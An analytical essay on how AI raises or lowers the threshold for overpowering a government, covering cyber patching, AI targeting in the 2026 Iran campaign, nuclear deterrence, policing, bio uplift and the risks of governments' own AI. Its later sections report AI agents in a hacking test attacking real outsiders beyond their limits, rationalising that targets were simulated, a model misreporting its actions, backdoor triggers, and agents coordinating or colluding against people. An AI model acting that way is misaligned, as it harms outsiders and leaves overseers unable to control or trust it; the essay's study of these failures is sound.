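Defenders' use of AI has probably raised the threshold for widely used products whose makers have money and their own engineers. Firefox is the clearest case, because Mozilla both found and fixed the flaws. A government that promptly installs updates to these products gets most of the benefit without running any AI itself.

A government that installs security updates late may end up worse off. Attackers can study each update to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes it easier to turn that knowledge into an attack. The same update to Firefox or Windows can therefore raise the threshold of a ministry that installs it promptly and lower that of a ministry that delays. Old systems built for a single government, like the contractor's tax system mentioned earlier, probably gained least.

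Power stations and water systems are harder to judge. Their operators are slow to update them, which favours attackers. But an attacker also needs to understand the machinery, and Stuxnet suggests that this can take far more resources than breaking in. Withers mentions the attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016, which cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people. Ukraine's government survived both attacks and, later, a full-scale invasion.

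None of the reports from autumn 2026 describes an AI-assisted attack that brought down a government or deprived one of an important function for long. This is some evidence that the threshold for overpowering a state through its computers is still well above what attackers have tried. It is weak evidence about what they could do, because a compromised network can look secure until the intruders disrupt it. US intelligence agencies have confirmed that Chinese hackers have extensively compromised American critical infrastructure, and say that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves to disrupt it in a major crisis or war.

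The number of serious attempts is also unknown. If attackers had made ten independent attempts to bring down a government this way and all had failed, the chance of success for each attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 failures, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent. Attackers may not have made even one such attempt with the newest AI.

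## How far AI strengthens armies, intelligence agencies and police

Breaking into a ministry's computers threatens a government only if somebody can exploit the confusion, and soldiers, intelligence officers and police may stop that person first. AI helps all three, but it raises the threshold much more against some attackers than others.

### Cheap prediction in war

AI makes prediction, meaning filling in missing information from available data, easier. When a product gets cheaper, the things people need to use with it become more valuable. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies this idea to AI prediction in war, where armies also need good data and clear judgment. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an everyday example. Software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies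 carrying an umbrella.

Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, lists four parts of a decision: data, prediction, judgment and action. If vehicles approach a border, satellite images of them are the data, and the conclusion that they are enemy tanks is the prediction. Deciding whether to fire now and risk a wider war takes judgment, and firing is the action. AI has mainly made prediction easier. A delivery company has millions of past deliveries to learn from and knows what it wants, whereas an army has few past wars that resemble the next one and faces an enemy who is trying to mislead it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect military AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy, and to make people more important in war.

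An essay on a nuclear-policy site run by CSIS, a Washington think tank, objects that the distinction between machine prediction and human judgment is becoming less clear. Software that ranks a thousand targets by importance has done some of the judging before an officer looks at the list.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The best evidence comes from the air campaign that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces used Maven, a software platform built by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day's pace didn't last, perhaps because planners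 had chosen many of the first day's targets in advance.

Maven puts radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one map. Image-recognition software draws a box around each possible target. When an officer selects one, the system compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or missile that could hit it. The officer orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models answer officers' questions, suggest plans and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

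Much of the gain comes from gathering data faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the assembling, the same people could do about 33 times as much analysis. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 performed as well as an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. Needing fewer staff could matter more to a small country than to the United States, because a small country may never have 2,000 people to spare for targeting. But it would still need sensors to find targets and weapons to hit them.

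Outside evidence supports the claim about speed. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared published figures and found that the Iran campaign hit more targets per day in its first days than any American or Israeli campaign in recent decades, and about twice as many as the Gaza campaign did in its opening days. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the researcher Steven Feldstein said armies had also used AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon, but not on this scale. It is harder to say how much of the pace was due to AI, because two air forces were bombing Iran at once and, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes, there is little clarity about exactly how the US military used Maven.

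Human judgment may be the next bottleneck, because officers supposedly review every target before a strike. If 20 officers each worked 12 hours a day and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have about 14 minutes for each. If the software proposed 10,000, they would have less than a minute and a half. The army would then have to find more reviewers, leave some targets alone or accept weaker checks.

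Bad data can also make a fast system fail. On the first day of the campaign, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the likely cause and new technology probably was not. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also blames people, but says AI tools almost certainly played some part in handling the target. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would lead us to expect this kind of failure, since faster software doesn't correct the outdated maps it relies on.

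Some armies also build AI into their weapons. A defender can jam the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, but a drone that recognises its target can continue its attack without the link. Insurgent groups can use such drones too, so the technology doesn't clearly favour governments.

Military AI helps a government under attack most when the enemy has to move tanks, ships or missile launchers, because sensors can detect them. It helps much less against 200 plotters who already live in the capital, or against someone who stops the army's pay. Even a very large number of successful strikes may not displace a government. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that almost seven months after the campaign against Iran began, Washington and Beijing were calling on Iran to honour a commitment, which implies that Iran still had a government able to do so. The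 American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, came closer to displacing a government. CSIS mentions reports that the Pentagon used the AI model Claude in that operation, but does not say what Claude contributed.

### A defence that endangers the neighbours

The United States used Maven to attack Iran, so the system lowered Iran's threshold. An attacker with better weapons and organisation can defeat a given defence with less capable AI.

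Suppose North would need AI of capability 10 to defeat its neighbour South. North then buys missiles and a targeting system, only to protect itself. With these it could defeat South using AI of capability 6, so South's threshold has fallen from 10 to 6 even though South has changed nothing. If South buys the same equipment in response, North's threshold falls too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

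Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard with targeting software, because a program that finds tanks can help defend a border or attack across it. Other uses of AI threaten nobody. A state that uses AI to repair flaws in its own payroll system, for example, raises its own threshold without lowering anyone else's. A government worried about an arms race therefore has a reason to begin with such uses.

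### Could AI find every nuclear weapon?

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion as long as enough of them would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Rodriguez, introducing an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says some theorists think advanced AI could remove this protection by finding and destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might reveal submarines in a "transparent ocean" or locate mobile launchers on land, and that much better missile defence might stop any missiles the enemy still fired.

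The guests in that interview, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, had written about the question in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They are on the sceptical side. One reason for scepticism is that a first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 200 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each:

| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all 210 |
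|---|---|
| 95% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 81% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

Even at 99.9 per cent, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one launcher survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. No leader could test the estimate by rehearsing the attack. The defender could also use AI to hide its launchers with better decoys or less predictable routes.

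As with the hundred offices that share software, the submarines' chances of being found may not be independent, because a new sensor that finds one may find all ten. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. The size of the lead probably matters most. If two rivals have similar AI, each may learn to hide about as quickly as the other learns to search. But if one is far ahead, it might perfect a search method before the other knows it needs a countermeasure.

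A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might prepare to launch them sooner, which would be dangerous even if the fear were mistaken. Nuclear weapons also raise the threshold only against attackers who have something to lose. They don't deter a group with no known location, a misaligned AI spread across thousands of computers or the government's own officers.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

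Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, because the state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI against them. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre.

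Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The episode suggests that governments take such plans seriously but may not carry them out.

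Sabotage limits the attacker's capability, A, without changing the threshold. To use it in time, a state must know how capable its rival's AI is. Suppose a state decides to act when its rival's AI appears twice as capable as its own. If the rival can hide six months of progress, and capability doubles every six months, the rival's AI will already be four times as capable. Nuclear deterrence faces less of this problem because a nuclear attack on a city is obvious.

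The plan also relies on data centres remaining easy to sabotage. If AI helps their owners find and fix nearly every software flaw, missiles may be the only way left for rivals to attack them, and a missile strike could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. A small state also can't credibly threaten a superpower's data centres, so it would depend on other countries to decide when to act. The proposal is convincing as a prediction of what a frightened nuclear power might do but less convincing as a stable system, although even an imperfect threat could slow a race and give defenders more time.

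### An understanding with no written text

In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that people would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would begin without a person involved. The second version is much narrower because it leaves out every smaller action.

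Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a more specific agreement that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). But Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds no agreed definitions and no way to hold states to that principle. Both countries have also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

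Because there is no definition, the whole campaign would have satisfied either version of the understanding if officers really did review all 13,000 targets in Iran. Neither country can easily check the other's compliance, because engineers could change a program that waits for approval into one that doesn't.

The two governments had also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. These steps may be more useful. If a malfunctioning drone fired on a ship, a working telephone line could help both sides confirm that nobody had ordered the attack. That would make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't help either country withstand a deliberate attack.

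### From collecting data to acting on a warning

Intelligence agencies raise the threshold mainly by giving other people time to act. They collect data, interpret it and warn those who can respond. For years they have collected far more than they could examine. In 2022 a senior executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts working every day.

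AI can examine those images first, count the vehicles at each military base and tell an analyst which numbers have changed. RUSI adds that language software can sift intercepted messages in several languages, although secret data are often too sparse and scattered for it to work well. Maven also has a tool that helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with foreign partners, a decision that is usually slow. That could help a small state, whose defence depends partly on timely intelligence from its allies.

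Plotters are harder to find than tanks because they are so rare. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning to overthrow the government. Software flags 90 of them, but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 1,100 is a plotter. If checking each person takes a detective one day, the agency needs roughly 450 detectives for a year. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and one flagged person in 12 would be a plotter. AI agents could do some of the checking, but someone would have to let them read the bank records and messages of many innocent people.

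One of the few error rates to become public is for Lavender, a system holding information on thousands of Palestinians that Israel used to produce targets for strikes during the war in Gaza. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Nilza Amaral of Chatham House says Lavender made errors in 10 per cent of cases. The newspaper repeats reports that intelligence officers at times spent 20 seconds checking a target. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and 18 of them would be wrong if the checks caught none of the errors. The 10 per cent figure doesn't show how many fighters the system missed, and a missed plotter may matter more to a government's survival than a false alarm.

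False alarms could do the most harm in systems that warn of a nuclear attack, where a leader may have only minutes to decide. An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that people must keep control of those systems until engineers can prevent AI from reporting patterns or facts that aren't real.

A correct warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. If AI cuts the time needed to spot a threat from two days to one hour, but ministers still take a week to respond, the total response time falls only from nine days to just over seven. A government that decides in advance who may act on a warning could gain more than one that buys a better detector.

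Government use of AI probably raises the threshold most against armies that have to gather near a border and large conspiracies that have to communicate, and less against a few people who meet in person. A misaligned AI would not need to gather vehicles that satellites could detect, so the first warning would more likely come from a company that runs computers or payments than from an intelligence agency.

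### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence on policing comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether local governments in China bought facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest. The study used 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. It also identified 28,023 contracts, out of almost three million government contracts, in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

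The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Using the averages the study reports, that means roughly 18 more incidents were followed by 0.7 more contracts, against an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because thunder and heavy rain affect whether people protest on a given day but don't by themselves lead the police to buy software. When the researchers looked only at changes in unrest that the weather could predict, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

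It was harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they already expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather that usually leads to unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This suggests that the police systems themselves had an effect, and that the result wasn't simply due to places with more AI being richer or better run. Police forces with more AI also hired fewer new officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

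The unrest data come from news reports in China, which censors its media. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have not generally censored reports of local unrest, and that a separate count gave similar results. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. The contract data end in 2019, so the study covers an older and narrower technology than today's AI agents. Newer figures, such as the US Justice Department's count of its AI uses, show how widely law enforcement has adopted AI but not what that AI has prevented.

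Stopping a protest is also very different from stopping an attempt to seize power. Facial recognition works best against people who have to appear in public, including a crowd outside a ministry or an armed faction driving into the capital. It may also help detectives trace a small group after an attack. It doesn't identify a hacker abroad or an AI agent, though it might identify somebody the agent pays to collect cash. Bad rulers can also use it to find people in a crowd.

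Weak states can buy this technology as well. In the study, winning a security contract after local unrest tripled the likelihood that a company would start to export. But a buyer also needs reliable photographs and addresses for its citizens, and officers who will go and find the people the system identifies. A government without these has trouble reaching anyone outside its immediate presence, a weakness Mann illustrated with the Red Queen.

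### An attack that avoids every armed force

A group can release a deadly pathogen without defeating an army or outnumbering the police. Intelligence officers and detectives might catch the group beforehand, but after a release, defence means detecting the outbreak, slowing it and treating people. As the earlier comparison of outcomes showed, such an attack could kill millions and still leave the government in place.

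Companies that make synthetic DNA can help stop an attack before a pathogen is released by checking each order against known pathogens and refusing the dangerous ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite this practice as a model for AI companies. Screening works only if nearly every seller takes part, because an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't.

If screening fails, early detection can still make a large difference. Suppose the number of infections doubles every three days, and a health ministry notices the outbreak at 10,000 infections. Twelve days earlier, there were only 625. AI might help the ministry detect it that early by spotting an unusual pattern in hospital records or sewage samples. It may also speed up the design of drugs and vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute them. Until those are ready, the country relies on masks, clean air and people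 keeping apart, which depend more on stockpiles and public trust than on AI.

How much AI helps an attacker is also uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, without instructions, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

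Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did get further through the individual steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

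So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. An effect at the top of that range would matter if many groups were trying. If 20 groups each had a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen without AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 18 per cent. That chance would rise to 25 per cent if AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.4, and to 41 per cent if it multiplied each by 2.62.

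The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. If capability has doubled every six months, the newest models are now more than five times as capable as the ones the volunteers used. Beginners' success rate may have risen much less, because some of the obstacles were the volunteers' own lack of manual skill rather than limits of the models. Only another trial with current models would show how much it has risen.

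## How a government's own AI can weaken its defences

When a government hands a task to AI, attackers gain a new target. A finance ministry that replaces its payment clerks with an AI system may catch far more fraud, but anyone who can disable that system can stop every payment. Adopting AI can therefore raise the danger threshold for one attacker and lower it for another.

Suppose a state has a defensive strength of 100, all of it from people. It retires 60 of that and adds AI worth 300, so its strength in normal use is 340. If the AI fails everywhere at once, the state has only the remaining 40, less than half of what it began with. If an attacker wins whenever it is stronger than the defence, the results are:

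| Attacker's strength | Before adopting AI | AI working | AI failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | State holds | State holds | State holds |
| 70 | State holds | State holds | Defence fails |
| 200 | Defence fails | State holds | Defence fails |

The threshold has risen from 100 to 340 against attackers who can't affect the AI, but fallen from 100 to 40 against those who can make it fail.

Whether adopting AI was worthwhile depends on which attackers the state faces. Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack of strength 70 and a 2 per cent chance of one of strength 200. Before adopting AI, the state could withstand only the weaker attack, so its chance of defeat was 2 per cent a year. With AI it can withstand both, but when the AI fails it can withstand neither. If the AI is out of action 5 per cent of the time and attacks come at random, the chance of defeat falls to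 1.1 per cent (5 per cent of 22 per cent). But if every attacker can cause the failure, or wait for one, the chance rises to 22 per cent.

The state could have kept all its staff, which would have given it 400 in normal use and 100 after a failure. Keeping them all costs more, and governments often buy AI partly to save on staff.

### One model in every office

If every agency depended on the same AI model, an outage at its supplier would stop all their AI systems at once. A mistake shared by all the systems could be worse because they would appear to be working.

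Suppose somebody sends 1,000 officials a forged order to stop soldiers' pay, and needs 200 of them to obey. If each official independently has a 10 per cent chance of obeying, about 100 will, and the chance of reaching 200 is practically zero. Now suppose the government replaces the officials with 1,000 copies of a model that follows only one forged order in 100. The average number of copies that obey is 10. But if all the copies respond identically to the same message, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 obey. Someone who tried 500 different forgeries would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works on every copy.

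Real copies would have different files and instructions, so their mistakes would overlap less than this. But an attacker with access to the same model can look for its mistakes before sending anything to the government.

Splitting the AI between two systems worth 150 each would leave the state with 190 if one failed. If each is down 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down only 0.25 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a data centre they both use, both are down about 0.7 per cent of the time. If half do, the figure is about 2.6 per cent, and the second system adds much less protection than the government probably expects.

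Shared causes can be hard to see in advance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by the same evaluation company. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

### Tampering before delivery

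An attacker could also corrupt a model before the government receives it by altering its training data, its parameters or the software around it. The altered model might serve a foreign state, a criminal group or one of the government's own leaders. AI systems may attempt such tampering too, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's July test when it submitted malicious code to a public software project.

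Testing can catch some altered models. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a buyer who runs 3,000 varied tests has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do so. But if it misbehaves only when it receives a particular phrase, even a million tests without that phrase will miss the problem. The buyer then has to know who could have changed the model, and whether the copy it received is the one the testers examined. It can check the copy fairly easily by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two. To find out who could have changed the model, it has to rely on the developer's records and the honesty of the developer's staff.

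In the example, tampering is more dangerous than a random breakdown because the attacker chooses the day the number falls from 340 to 40. A government that buys AI in a hurry has less time to check for tampering.

### The July test

An AI system can act against its users' wishes without anyone tampering with it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, asking each to do tasks such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

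The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. Three days is a long time for an agent to operate unsupervised, and this happened at an organisation that knows more about testing AI than most ministries do.

The conditions encouraged the behaviour. AISI allowed internet access, removed the safeguards and didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. A ministry could avoid most of these conditions, but badly written instructions and near-impossible targets are common in large organisations. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

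Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious case to find out why it happened. An agent's software periodically condenses the history of a long task into a summary, which the model then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

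With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut the attacks to three runs out of 25, but a 12 per cent failure rate would be alarming in a system that controls payments or weapons.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One of its arguments was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. They add that such reasoning can make harmful actions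 harder for monitors to catch.

Interviewing an AI system is a poor way for a government to find out how it will behave. The system could give a sensible answer when an official asks whether it would ever attack an outsider, and still attack one partway through a difficult task.

### Do other developers' models fail too?

To see whether the problem was peculiar to one model, the same researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models. They counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task:

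| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Models from both companies failed in the same way but at very different rates, so an agency's choice of model could matter a great deal. Failure rates varied as much among each company's models as between the two companies.

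Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but its true failure rate on tasks like these could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Suspicion of an alignment test was also much more common in runs of the newer Anthropic models, and this may explain some of their improvement. GPT-6 Astra's output described the results it received as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs, so its 32 per cent failure rate may not reflect how it would act on a real network.

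An agency might use one company's model to check another's. How well this works depends on how often both fail on the same task. If Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra failed independently, both would fail in about 19 per cent of the scenarios. But their overall rates are consistent with any figure from zero to 32 per cent, which is what it would be if GPT-6 Astra failed only where Mythos 5 did. A government buying a second model as a safeguard should ask for the joint failure rate, because it can't be calculated from the two models' separate success rates.

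Other evidence is more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported no confirmed cases of research sabotage by four frontier models. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, 9.2 million of which showed possible signs of internet access, and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

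Four incidents in 9.2 million is about one in 2.3 million. At that rate, a government whose agents performed a million tasks a day would have a serious incident every two or three days. The true rate for office work may be much lower, since all four incidents happened during hacking tests. But a government will run so many tasks that it has to plan for rare failures.

### A model OpenAI didn't release

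Sometimes the developer finds the problem first. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it dropped the release in September because the model fell short of the company's standards. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope its users had authorised and one on reporting what it had done.

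An official can correct an AI agent that oversteps its authority if the agent admits it, but if the agent misreports its actions, the official won't know there is anything to correct until the damage appears.

The decision suggests that OpenAI's tests can catch a bad model and that the company will sometimes lose money by acting on them. It also shows that the newest model isn't always the safest, which complicates the advice to keep the adoption lag short. In this case, a government had to give up little capability to avoid a system that might act outside its orders. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. If capability doubles every six months, a month's delay leaves a government's AI about 11 per cent less capable than the frontier.

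Developers can also stop work on short notice. OpenAI's *path to astra* says the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI used the time to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Models already in service can keep running during a training pause, but a government waiting for upgrades should expect some to arrive late or never.

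### Would rival AIs hold one another back?

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that if AIs have aims that differ from people's and are willing to act together, people won't be protected by the fact that many governments and companies have AI, because the contest is then between all the AIs and all the people. If the AIs don't act together, other governments' and companies' systems can help stop one that turns on its users, which he calls a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new military technology. He also doubts that warning signs would give enough time to respond, because AIs might act like people in a revolution, who can go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to win together.

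The earlier example can show how many AIs would have to rebel together to be stronger than everyone else. Suppose five governments each have 40 units of strength from people and 300 from AI. If one government's AI rebels and everyone else helps to stop it, it has 300 units against 1,400. If two rebel, they have 600 against 1,100. If three rebel, they have 900 against 800 and are stronger. If all five rebel, they have 1,500 against the people's 200.

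So a balance of power can survive some cooperation among AIs, as long as most of them stay loyal. But the calculation assumes that rival governments help one another. If they don't, the first government has a strength of 40 against its own AI's 300. A balance that protects humanity may therefore not protect a government whose own AI has failed.

The first of three main replies to Karnofsky is that AIs from different developers may have different aims, so one might gain more by exposing another's plot than by joining it. This seems right but incomplete, since human plotters with conflicting aims have often worked together until they won.

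The second argument is that separate training should produce separate faults. The table of eight models weakens this argument, since both companies' models attacked outsiders to complete a task. Järviniemi and colleagues also refer to incidents involving models from Meta and Google. Similar commercial pressure to build models that finish tasks could produce similar faults without any contact between the developers. But two models with the same faults don't necessarily have a shared goal, which a revolt would require.

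There is some evidence that agents cooperate without being asked to. During the July test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* identifies the model as Mythos 5. The agents were helping each other with a task people had set them, which is very different from conspiring against those people. But they coordinated across separate runs without anyone arranging it, so a defence that relies on AIs being unable to find each other looks weaker.

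The third counter-reply is to limit the AIs' permissions, which works regardless of their goals. Suppose a ministry's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day and attempt something forbidden in one task in 10,000, or five times a day. If access controls stop 99 per cent of these attempts, one gets through about every 20 days, and it can do little harm if the agent can read the payroll but not change it. AISI drew a similar lesson from July, that containment shouldn't depend on a model respecting its limits.

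Limits also reduce what the AI can contribute. An agent that needs a person's approval before disconnecting a computer will respond more slowly to an attack at three in the morning. If the limits cut the AI's value from 300 to 200, the state has 240 in normal use, still far more than it began with. Limiting the AI is the most convincing of the three replies because a government can do it alone, although the limits become harder to maintain as officials get used to the AI and grant it more access.

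### When the supplier and the government fall out

A government can also lose access to its AI in a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose.

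Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how quickly the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic ended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

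Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them unlawful. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, on the government-technology site Nextgov, that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

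That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. To a military planner, this resembles tampering by the supplier before delivery, because the planner can't rely on a system whose maker might disagree with the plan. But the department's remedy was to remove a system it was already using, so it loses the same capability, though on a timetable it controls.

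Attackers could strike before the 180 days are over. If all of the example state's AI came from one supplier, its strength would be 40 from the day the AI stopped until a replacement worked. If two suppliers each provided half and only one stopped, its strength would be 190. The Pentagon has alternatives. Nextgov reported in July that the military planned to add more models to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, which had almost 1.7 million users.

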